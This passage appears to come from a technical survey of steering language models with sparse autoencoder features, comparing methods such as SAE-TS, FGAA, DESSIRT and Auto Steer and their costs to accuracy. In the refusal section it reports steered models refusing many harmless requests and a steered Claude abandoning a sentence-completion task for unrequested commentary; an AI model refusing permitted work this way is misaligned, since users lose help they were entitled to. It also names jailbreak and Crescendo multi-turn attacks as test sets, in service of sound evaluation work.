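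In the larger Gemma model, the features that needed little steering strength had neighbours about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that needed more. But Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 disturbed more features in later layers, so choosing the features that respond most easily could mean choosing those with the most side effects. Khan and colleagues left this possibility for future work.

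## Building a steering direction from several features while limiting side effects

A well-chosen feature can still make a poor steering vector. An SAE learns its decoder directions to reconstruct activations, and its training loss doesn't depend on how those directions affect later layers. The SAE may also have split the concept over several features, or have no feature for it at all. In a 16,384-feature SAE for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Chalnev and colleagues found no feature that was active only on London, so they combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

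Features with similar decoder directions don't always have similar effects. In an early experiment on the first Gemma model, the same researchers looked for features related to a wedding feature. Those with similar decoder directions included parents and siblings, while those with similar effects on the text included wedding invitations, brides and grooms, ceremonies and venues. The researchers picked these features by hand, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests looking for steering vectors by their effects.

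### Predicting what a vector will do

The way Chalnev and colleagues measured a feature's effect, by comparing SAE activations on steered and unsteered text, works for any vector, not just a decoder direction. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), uses many such measurements to work backwards from a desired effect to a vector:

1. Take 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE on the same layer.
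2. For each one, find the strength at which steering raises the model's loss by 0.5, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.65.
3. Steer at that strength and measure the change in every feature of the smaller SAE.
4. Fit a linear map that predicts these changes from the direction, scaled to length 1.
5. Use the map to construct a vector for the target feature.

For a vector $x$, the map predicts that the average activation of feature $j$ will change by

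$$\hat y_j = m_j \cdot x + b_j$$

where the fit determines the vector $m_j$ and the number $b_j$. The $b_j$ are the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the direction. The largest belong to features that are active on a large share of all text, such as one for repeated patterns and one that is active at almost every position.

The steering vector for feature $j$ is

$$s = \frac{m_j}{\lVert m_j \rVert} - \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}, \qquad u = \sum_k b_k\, m_k$$

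scaled to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the target feature. The second subtracts a direction associated with the general effects of steering.

This formula does not directly limit changes to the other features, but Chalnev and colleagues argue that the choice of strength in step 2 limits them indirectly. Suppose two vectors each raise the target feature by 0.1 per unit of strength, but the first also disturbs many other features. The first might reach the loss limit at a strength of 20, and the second at 60. Their recorded effects on the target would then be 2 and 6, so the fit would favour the second vector.

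They also tried to solve for a vector that raises the target and leaves all other predicted activations unchanged, using the pseudoinverse, the standard method for this. On the test described below, its average score was 0.120, much worse than SAE-TS (0.360) and slightly worse than the feature's own decoder direction (0.129). This is probably because the vector has far fewer entries than there are features to keep unchanged, so the solution mostly cancels small predicted changes, many of which may be errors in the fit.

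The subtracted term is a general correction, the same for every concept, and it strongly affects the result. If it is perpendicular to $m_j$, the final vector points 45 degrees away from $m_j$, and steering at a strength of 100 applies about 71 units of the correction. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with the correction alone, the coherence rating given by GPT-4o mini rose from 0.64 to a peak of 0.72 at a strength of 60. They suspect that the rise may be an artefact, because the correction also put a proper noun into almost every text, and GPT-4o mini may have rated such texts as more coherent. Subtracting the same correction from a difference-in-means direction would show how much of the method's advantage comes from this term.

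### Results on nine topics

Chalnev and colleagues tested the vectors on the base versions of two Gemma 2 models, with nine targets such as London, weddings, anger and the French language. For each setting, the models generated 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 1 to 10 on the target concept and on coherence. The researchers rescaled the average ratings to between 0 and 1, multiplied them, and reported the highest product across steering strengths.

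Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, repeated the test with 100 texts per setting and added their own method, FGAA. The average scores were:

| Method | 2B, Chalnev and colleagues | 2B, Soo and colleagues | 9B, Chalnev and colleagues | 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
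| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

The scores for the first three methods agree closely. This shows that the results are repeatable but doesn't independently confirm them, since Soo and colleagues used the same topics, judge and fitted maps.

In the smaller model, SAE-TS almost tripled the average score of steering directly with a feature's decoder direction. Much of this gap came from the London topic, where SAE-TS scored 0.538 and the decoder direction scored 0.006, but without London the averages would still be 0.338 and 0.144. In the larger model, SAE-TS had a less consistent advantage over difference in means. Each method scored higher on four topics, and they nearly tied on anger.

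Texts with the same product can differ in coherence. A concept rating of 0.9 and a coherence rating of 0.4 give 0.36, and so do two ratings of 0.6, but most users would prefer the more coherent text. SAE-TS can also narrow the subject at high strengths. Above a strength of 160, well beyond the best value, the London texts were almost all about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. If each of the 50,000 measurements used 896 continuations, as in the earlier experiment on single features, it would require about 45 million short texts. Each layer needs its own set of measurements. Soo and colleagues worked only on layer 12 because no other maps were publicly available.

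Chalnev and colleagues learned a single rotation that turns decoder directions into effective steering vectors for features missing from the measured SAE. The rotation applies to features from any SAE on the same layer without further measurements. The average score was 0.312, lower than SAE-TS but well above difference in means. Scores ranged from 0.531 for weddings to 0.087 for Christianity.

### Feature-guided activation additions

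SAE-TS needs a person to pick the target feature. Feature-guided activation additions (FGAA) choose several features automatically from example texts. Soo and colleagues used small sets of short examples. For love, they listed ten with the concept, such as "I love you", and ten without it, such as "I don't care". The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the difference in mean activation for every feature.
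2. Set it to zero for features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and for those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text.
3. Keep the largest positive differences.
4. Use these differences as weights in the map from SAE-TS.

The last step replaces $m_j$ in the SAE-TS formula with $\sum_i w_i m_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The correction stays the same. When only one feature remains, the method is identical to SAE-TS with an automatically chosen feature.

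Soo and colleagues tried one to eight features for each topic and kept the number that scored best. They had also planned to steer the model away from features typical of the contrasting texts, but this often made results worse. For praise, the positive features were mostly about encouragement and admiration, while the negative ones ranged from crime to sarcasm and fatigue. Suppressing such a varied set may remove language that the model needs for ordinary sentences.

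Automatically chosen features are not always easy to interpret. For praise, the highest-weighted feature is labeled "sentence starters and transitional phrases", and the fifth is for mathematical notation. Either the labels are poor or the few short examples differ in more than the concept.

FGAA beat the other methods on eight of the nine topics in the smaller model, with the largest gain over SAE-TS on praise (0.591 against 0.268). In the larger model, it beat them on only four, and more than half of its total gain over SAE-TS came from one topic, love. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the number of features could be adjusted for each topic in FGAA, while only the steering strength could be adjusted in the other methods.

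These scores are again the concept score multiplied by the coherence score. Soo and colleagues also measured the steered model's perplexity on ordinary web text, and for every method it began to rise markedly at a strength of about 40. In the same model, the strength that scored highest for "love" was 80. So the strength with the highest product can make the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

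### Denoised concept vectors

Denoised concept vectors (SDCV), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep the difference-in-means direction but strengthen the part that comes from selected features. As Morise describes the method, it scores each feature by

$$s_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{V_i^+ + V_i^-}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in its mean activation between texts with and without the concept, and $V_i^+$ and $V_i^-$ are the variances in the two groups. Of the two example features in the section on class separation, A has a larger difference in means but varies so much that its score is 0.03, while B scores 4.

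The score also depends on the scale of a feature's activations. If all of a feature's activations doubled, the difference would double but the variances would quadruple, so the score would halve even though the feature separated the texts just as well. Dividing by standard deviations instead would avoid this.

The method then multiplies the activations of the selected features by a factor $m$, decodes the result, restores the reconstruction error and takes the difference between the two groups' averages. Before scaling to length 1, this works out as

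$$v = (\bar x^+ - \bar x^-) + (m - 1)\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features. With $m = 1$, the result is simply the difference in means. With a large $m$, it is close to a weighted sum of the selected decoder directions. The method therefore doesn't remove the unselected features but makes their share of the vector smaller. It includes no prediction of what the vector will do to the text.

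### DESSIRT

Morise's method, DESSIRT, does include such a prediction, but calculates it from the SAE's weights instead of generating text. It describes a set of texts by the probability that each feature is active, and measures the distance between two sets by adding up the Jensen-Shannon divergences of all features. The method aims to find a vector that brings the model's ordinary activity as close as possible to that of the target texts.

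For this, the method needs to know how a push changes each probability. Morise approximates the probability with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small push of strength $\alpha$ along a vector $v$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha} = \beta\, p_i (1 - p_i)\,(w_i \cdot v)$$

where $w_i$ contains the feature's encoder weights and $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve. If the same push affects two features' encoders equally, one that is active half the time changes about 25 times as fast as one that is active 1% of the time, since $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.01$.

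The steering vector is a weighted sum of decoder directions with weights $z$. To second order, the change in divergence from the target texts is

$$\tilde J(z) = t^\top z + \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z$$

where $t$ contains the benefit or harm of adding each feature on its own and $Q$ accounts for how the features' effects combine. Both come from the SAE's weights and the measured probabilities.

DESSIRT adds features one at a time. At each step, it calculates how much every remaining feature would reduce the divergence given those already in the vector, adds the best one and recalculates all the weights. Suppose features 1 and 2 have nearly the same effect and feature 3 has a separate one, with $t = (-1, -0.9, -0.5)$, ones on the diagonal of $Q$, and 0.9 for the interaction between 1 and 2:

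| | Reduction on its own | Reduction after adding feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.500 | – |
| Feature 2 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A simple ranking would select features 1 and 2, while DESSIRT selects 1 and 3. DESSIRT's selection is useful when an SAE has split a concept into several similar features, because including all of them makes the steering vector longer without adding anything new.

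To limit side effects, the method calculates a second divergence, usually from ordinary language, and excludes any candidate feature that would raise it above a fixed budget. This also excludes features for which the formula gives an extremely large weight. The method applies the budget only when choosing each new feature, so the final vector can still exceed it. A lower budget also did not always give better text in Morise's tests. The user still has to search for the overall strength, since $\beta$ is unknown.

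To check the approximation, Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B at a single token in one layer and measured the divergence from the target texts in that layer and four later ones. The divergence followed a roughly parabolic curve as the steering strength changed, as the second-order formula predicts, and reached its minimum at similar strengths in all five layers. Little of the effect carried over to the next token, so the steering has to be repeated during generation.

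### Seven types of question

Morise tested DESSIRT on a task in which the model writes one question about a debate topic such as compulsory voting. The prompt doesn't specify the type of question, and steering has to produce one of seven types: criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives. For alternatives, the model might write "How else could a country raise turnout?"

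DeepSeek 3.2 wrote example questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B removed those that didn't fit their type, which left 10,000 to 16,000 per type. Qwen also assigned the steered questions on 200 new topics to the seven types and scored each question from 0 to 5 for fluency and format. This score mostly reflects whether the output is a single short question, so a fluent explanation followed by a question would get only 2.

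In this experiment, the budget measured distance from all seven sets of questions combined, not from ordinary text. It could make the model less likely to write something other than a question, but the results don't show how well a budget based on ordinary text would work.

For Gemma 2 9B, Morise reported the largest share of questions of the right type among settings with an average format score of at least 4.9. At layer 31, the results were:

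| Question type | DESSIRT | SDCV | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.820 |

Most of DESSIRT's advantage over SDCV comes from questions about scope. Without them, DESSIRT averages 0.949 and SDCV 0.932. With 200 questions per type, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. At layer 20, the two methods averaged nearly the same, at 0.865 and 0.858, and SDCV did better on scope questions.

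Scope also accounts for much of prompting's lower average. The judge may have applied a narrower definition of such questions than the prompt conveyed. Both steering methods could learn this definition from their examples, which the same judge had filtered. Including a few of these examples in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Morise trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on one middle layer and required a format score of only 4.5. The results for five of the types were:

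| Question type | DESSIRT | SDCV | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 0.440 | 0.385 | 0.855 |
| Scope | 0.495 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| Consequences | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Evidence | 0.850 | 0.490 | 0.545 |
| Alternatives | 0.895 | 0.570 | 0.770 |

DESSIRT was much better than SDCV on evidence and alternatives but clearly worse on scope. Prompting scored 4.08 on format for evidence and alternatives, below the cut-off, so these two comparisons do not control for format.

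DESSIRT's best score for causes was about 0.7 without the cut-off, but 0.44 when the format score had to be 4.5 or more. Morise suggests that the model rarely asks questions about causes by itself, so steering has to move it further from its usual output.

In a second experiment, Morise used a simpler version of DESSIRT, which ignores $Q$ and has no budget, to make Llama respond safely to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With ten features, this version had the best overall safety scores of the methods tested and a fluency score of 4.99 out of 5. The fluency score is weak evidence of how well the model writes longer answers, because a short refusal is easy to write well.

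Only four of the ten chosen features were clearly related to safety, compliance or refusal. The others responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". SDCV's top features were much more active on one group of texts than on the other, whereas many of DESSIRT's top features had similar probabilities in both. The features that best distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones may therefore not be the best for moving the model from one to the other.

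### Gradient steps on sparse features

All the methods so far add a fixed vector. In *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) instead calculate a separate change for each text. They edit the attention part of a middle layer. At every token position, this part computes query vectors, which determine how much information to take from each earlier position. Units called attention heads perform this computation in parallel, and the researchers trained a separate SAE on each head's queries.

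The method needs labelled examples of several styles. It encodes them with the SAEs and averages the feature activations for each style $k$ to obtain a prototype $c_k$. To steer an answer, it first lets the model write one normally and encodes the queries as $z$. It then changes $z$ in small steps to increase

$$P(T \mid z) = \frac{e^{-d_T}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

where $T$ is the target style and $d_k$ is the distance from $z$ to prototype $c_k$. Finally, it decodes the changed features and puts the new queries back into the model.

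Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, use squared distances, for which the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_z \log P(T \mid z) = 2\left(c_T - \sum_k P(k \mid z)\, c_k\right)$$

With only two styles, the steering direction always follows the difference between the two prototypes, so the method amounts to a difference in means in SAE feature space, with a strength that depends on the text. With more styles, the direction can also depend on the text, because the prototypes nearest to the current text get the most weight.

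Their main writing task was feedback on short C++ programs at six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale running from remembering facts to creating something new. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and first fine-tuned it on this task. In the 2025 paper, the best set of prototypes assigned 43% of examples to the right level, compared with 17% for guessing, so the prototypes are only a rough guide to the style. With 300 examples per level, accuracy was highest at the weakest sparsity penalty.

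The 2026 paper compares several methods using AxBench's three criteria. It also reports how often GPT-4o classified the feedback as the target level. These are averages over the six levels, with the ratings out of 2:

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Overall score | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, residual stream | 0.42 | 1.90 | 0.77 | 22.2% |
| Fixed vector added to the queries | 0.46 | 1.96 | 0.85 | 16.5% |
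| Gradient steps on the queries, no SAE | 0.48 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 21.1% |
| Gradient steps on SAE features | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0.92 | 25.4% |

Fluency was nearly the same for the three methods that edit queries, so using SAE features gave a higher concept rating without reducing fluency. But the rating was only slightly higher than for gradient steps without an SAE (0.50 against 0.48).

The overall scores are harmonic means of the average ratings. Like the scores of Arad and colleagues, they therefore tend to be higher than those AxBench's procedure would give. For example, the SAE method scored 0.35 at the "remember" level with an average concept rating of only 0.13, but AxBench's procedure would have given it at most 0.2.

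The fixed vector had an overall score of 0.85, even though it produced almost the same mix of levels whatever the target. A method that ignores the target will produce the target level in 16.7% of cases on average, because its shares for the six levels add up to 100%. The fixed vector's rate of 16.5% is therefore no better than ignoring the target. The best rate, 25.4%, is a real but modest improvement.

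The 2026 paper also tests an adaptation of SAE-SSV, a method for supervised steering in SAE space. The adaptation encodes labelled examples with the query SAEs and uses the difference between the class averages as a fixed steering direction. Every feature contributes in proportion to how much its average differs between classes, without a separate selection step. The adaptation reached the target level in 17.1% of cases, so it too had almost no control over the style. This result may not apply to the original method, which edits the residual stream.

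The same adaptation did much better on a planning task, in which the model had to find a short, safe or long path through a grid. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its success rates were 54.8%, 14.2% and 8.2% respectively, compared with 55.5%, 15.2% and 8.4% for gradient steps on SAE features. The gradient method also produced slightly fewer invalid paths. These small differences suggest that most of the benefit came from the class averages rather than the gradient steps.

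Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas found some evidence that sparsity limits side effects. They compared the SAEs with autoencoders trained with a penalty that does not favour sparse features. When they steered toward one type of path, the distances to the prototypes of the other types changed up to 4.9 times as much without sparsity. They measured this within each autoencoder, though, not in the generated text. Their test of truthful answers used gradient steps without an SAE, so it provides no evidence about sparse features.

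### Which comparisons hold fluency fixed

The experiments treat fluency in different ways, which makes it hard to rank the methods across papers:

| Comparison | Treatment of fluency |
|---|---|
| SAE-TS and FGAA against simpler vectors | Best product of concept and coherence |
| DESSIRT against SDCV, Gemma | Best concept score with a format score of at least 4.9 out of 5 |
| DESSIRT against SDCV, Llama | Best concept score with a format score of at least 4.5 |
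| DESSIRT's best scores without a cut-off | Concept only |
| Gradient methods, AxBench ratings | Fluency reported separately but not fixed |
| Gradient methods and SAE-SSV, target level | Concept only |

A cut-off guarantees only a minimum format score, so methods that pass it can still differ in fluency. For questions about consequences on Llama, DESSIRT scored 0.970 with a format score of 4.57, while SDCV scored 0.900 with 4.99. Both passed the cut-off of 4.5, but a cut-off of 4.9 would have excluded this DESSIRT setting, and SDCV might have won. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for each method, report each method's best concept score at several levels of fluency, and take the final scores from new prompts.

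## Checking the cost to accuracy and other behaviour

Steered text can be rated highly for fluency and for expressing the intended concept even when the model gets facts wrong or fails at tasks it could do before. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini, the model's output credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic-book series that began 30 years after his death.

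Steering can make a model less accurate while its prose still reads well. At most points in a sentence, several next words would be acceptable, so the model's probabilities can shift considerably without spoiling the sentence. Facts leave less room for error, and in a calculation usually only one number is right. If a model gets each step of a six-step problem right 97% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 83% of the time. If steering lowers the rate to 84% per step, it solves only about 35%. O'Brien and colleagues measured a drop of about this size on school maths problems with their strongest steering.

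Steering can also make a model fail at its task while its text stays fluent. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) shows what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote when asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias raised to a factor of 5, it gave one ending and added a comment on nursing as a historically female profession. At a factor of 12, it never completed the sentence and instead wrote mostly readable text about getting more men into elementary teaching.

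### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | Lost facts and mistakes in multi-step problems |
| Prompts unrelated to the concept | Changes in opinions, style or habits that nobody intended |
| Behaviours close to the target | Overshooting, such as refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones |
| The same goal pursued by prompting | Whether the cost comes from the goal or from the steering |

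Steering should be compared with prompting, because a model that has to be funny while it answers a law exam might do worse however it is made funny. For the comparison to be fair, the prompt and the steering should change the behaviour by similar amounts, since a prompt that has no effect won't reduce accuracy either. Duan's predictions of side effects, which are based on an SAE's weights, are so far too weak to replace any of these tests.

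The most common knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that falls from 69% to 36% has therefore lost three quarters of its margin over guessing.

### Strengthening refusal

The first detailed measurements of these costs date from late 2024. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often, and trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. To find candidates, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and kept the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which left fewer than 100. They then clamped features to a value of 12 and counted refusals on 250 other prompts. They chose feature 22373 because it had the strongest and most consistent effect.

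For the main tests, they used two sets of single requests. Wild Guard includes prompts modelled on real jailbreaks, both harmful and harmless. XSTest has simpler ones, including harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" They also ran Crescendo, an attack that works towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. All figures are percentages:

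| | No steering | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.5 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
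| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model safer by these measures, but mostly by making it refuse more requests, whether harmful or not. On Wild Guard, clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals by 32 percentage points for harmful requests and by 35 for harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates measures how well the model tells the requests apart. It fell from 52 points to 50 at a clamp of 10 and to 28 at a clamp of 12, so the feature evidently promotes refusal without improving the model's judgement of when to refuse.

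The system prompt, which told the model to consider safety before it answered, also increased refusals of harmless XSTest requests, and by more than either strength of steering did. But it hardly changed accuracy on the three knowledge and reasoning tests, whereas steering lowered accuracy on all three.

O'Brien and colleagues found that steering lowered the model's accuracy in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as maths. The steered model chose option C far more often than the others. Refusals can't explain the drop, because there were none in its benchmark answers, and neither can the SAE's reconstruction error, which the researchers had added back to the model's activations.

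Steering with the philosophy feature also lowered accuracy, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did, so the loss was not specific to safety features. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests from 59.8% to 80.0% and of harmless ones from 3.1% to 11.9%, a better balance than in Phi-3. MMLU accuracy still fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when it is needed, for example when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is harmful. The model would then answer most maths questions without steering and keep its normal accuracy on them. Harmless requests that look suspicious would still go to the steered model, which already refuses too many of them.

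### Features related to social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published a month earlier, in October 2024, reported a more favourable result. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, taken from the SAE with 34 million features, and tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, stayed fairly stable for almost all the features at factors between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range.

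Within this range, steering still had clear effects. Raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the model's score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7% on BBQ, a question-answering test for nine kinds of social bias, without reducing accuracy on the test. A similar feature for neutrality also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

Other features had effects one would not expect from their labels. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, perhaps because the model overemphasised gender. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature is not necessarily active on text about age. On political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by about 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while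 a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised that share by only 3.9 points.

The spill-over from abortion to immigration looks like a flaw in steering, but prompting had a similar effect. In the appendix, Durmus reports what happened when the researchers instead told the model to hold certain views:

| Method | Effect on answers about the target topic | Effect on answers about the other topic | Ratio |
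|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the anti-abortion feature | about 50 points | 21.6 points | 0.43 |
| Five prompts about abortion | 12.8% to 83.0% | 16.3% to 51.5% | 0.50 |
| Five prompts about immigration | 4.3% to 55.2% | 29.6% to 51.9% | 0.44 |

With either method, answers on the other topic moved nearly half as much as those on the target topic. The model probably learned from its training text that the two views tend to go together, so a more precise steering vector might not remove the effect. The gender feature's effect on age bias could have a different cause, since there is no such comparison for it.

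The accuracy estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question, and with only nine factors tested, the edges of the safe range are known only roughly. The range may also be narrower for anyone who wants visible changes in free text, because a small push can change which option a model picks on a contested question without changing its prose much. If the factors have the same unit as in the Golden Gate experiment, that experiment's clamp of ten times the maximum was well outside the range. Phi-3 Mini had hardly any safe range. O'Brien and colleagues found in early trials that its text mostly began to change at clamps above 10, but at 10 the model had already lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU.

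### Goodfire's Auto Steer

Both of these experiments used features that researchers had picked by hand. More recent work has tested automatic selection. Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire, needs only a short description of the desired behaviour, such as "be funny". It then works in four steps:

1. Generate example texts that show the behaviour and others that don't.
2. Find the SAE features that distinguish the two groups.
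3. Optimise the activation value for each of these features.
4. Return a short list of features and values to apply while the model writes.

The selection therefore starts from class separation, though the third step adjusts the values afterwards.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested the tool with 14 behaviours, from humorous and empathetic to technical and misleading. They gave each steered model 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and asked it to reason step by step before it answered. GPT-4o mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 for the target behaviour and for coherence. "Both" in the table means Auto Steer together with a prompt:

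| | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

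Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than the prompt did, but accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than with prompting in the smaller model and 13.5 points lower in the larger one. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the behaviour and improved accuracy and coherence in the smaller model. In the larger model, it restored some accuracy and coherence but weakened the behaviour.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. The prompt raised the larger model's behaviour score by only 0.02, so it is unsurprising that accuracy held up. Prompting did far better than SAE features in AxBench, but AxBench used forceful instructions to include the concept, while Sprejer and colleagues added only the short description of the behaviour. A more forceful prompt might have matched Auto Steer's behaviour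 score, and its accuracy would then be the right one to compare with Auto Steer's.

The task may also have put prompting at a disadvantage. A smaller pilot in January 2025 used open-ended requests instead of exam questions. In most cases, prompting changed the behaviour at least as much as Auto Steer did. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. When a language model chose three features from a search list, the larger Llama model scored better on both measures than it did with Auto Steer.

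The loss of accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. In the 8B model, accuracy with Auto Steer was 60.8% for "concise" and 61.4% for "persuasive", but 33.3% for "emotional", 32.2% for "humorous" and 24.7% for "educational". The smaller differences mean little, because with 171 questions and an accuracy of about 65%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 5 points. The large drops are real, but they don't consist only of lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it in the required format, even if the model could have answered correctly. They say that these formatting failures happened mainly in incoherent responses.

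The behaviours that reduced accuracy most were mostly ones that exam answers normally lack. Without steering, the models already scored 4.9 for "professional" but only about 1 for "humorous". The loss could therefore come from the behaviour itself or from the steering. Sprejer and colleagues attribute it to the steering, because accuracy for "educational" recovered from 24.7% to 50.9% when they added the prompt to the steering, and prompting alone caused no comparable loss in any method's average. The evidence would be stronger if the prompts alone had made the model as humorous or emotional as steering did.

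Coherence is only a rough guide to accuracy. Responses with a coherence near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, and those with a coherence of 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. But the correlation between the two for individual responses was only about 0.3, so coherence accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right. Someone who kept only the coherent answers would discard many errors but would still have to check the answers they kept.

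The evaluation used Auto Steer's default strength throughout. A lower strength might have kept most of the intended behaviour with much smaller side effects, and the default may suit the larger model better. The experiment therefore measures what a user gets without tuning, but provides little evidence of the best that steering with these features could do.

Steering does not have to lower accuracy. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports a gain of 3.3% on MMLU, with half the side effects of fine-tuning. The method selects features whose activations during generation correlate with success on the task, then checks them by intervening. Because the steering was aimed at accuracy, the result doesn't show that one can add humour or refusals without lowering accuracy.

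### Steering the output language

SAE features have done comparatively well at making a model answer in a particular language. One likely reason is that language affects almost every word, so a feature that is active throughout a German text is well suited to steering at every token. Andrylie and colleagues selected for such features by keeping only those that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in a language. They found 540 among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers.

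In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 sentences through three models in six languages. For each sentence, they took a feature's median activation over the tokens, then subtracted its average over the other five languages. The median is zero unless a feature is active on about half the tokens or more, so this score also favours features that stay active. They used the score as the steering strength, so the change is about as large as the normal difference between languages. This probably helps keep the vectors within their usual range.

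They asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, so that steering had to supply the language. These are averages over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Right language, prompting | Right language, SAE feature | BLEU, prompting | BLEU, SAE feature |
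|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 96% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 91% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 91% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

A single feature was almost as reliable as naming the language in the prompt. An older method that edits individual neurons reached only 5%, 25% and 45%. The SAE figures are slightly inflated because Zwirner and colleagues tried the top three features in every layer on this task and reported the best one's score on it.

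The steered models' translations were mostly correct despite much lower BLEU scores, but the models kept writing after finishing them. One continued a Spanish sentence with a long string of "2.2.2.2". If a model writes a perfect 30-word translation and then 98 words of junk, only 30 of the 128 words match the reference, and BLEU falls from 100 to about 22. Cutting off the text after the translation would show how much steering reduces translation quality. The junk is still a side effect, because it makes the model a worse translator for most users.

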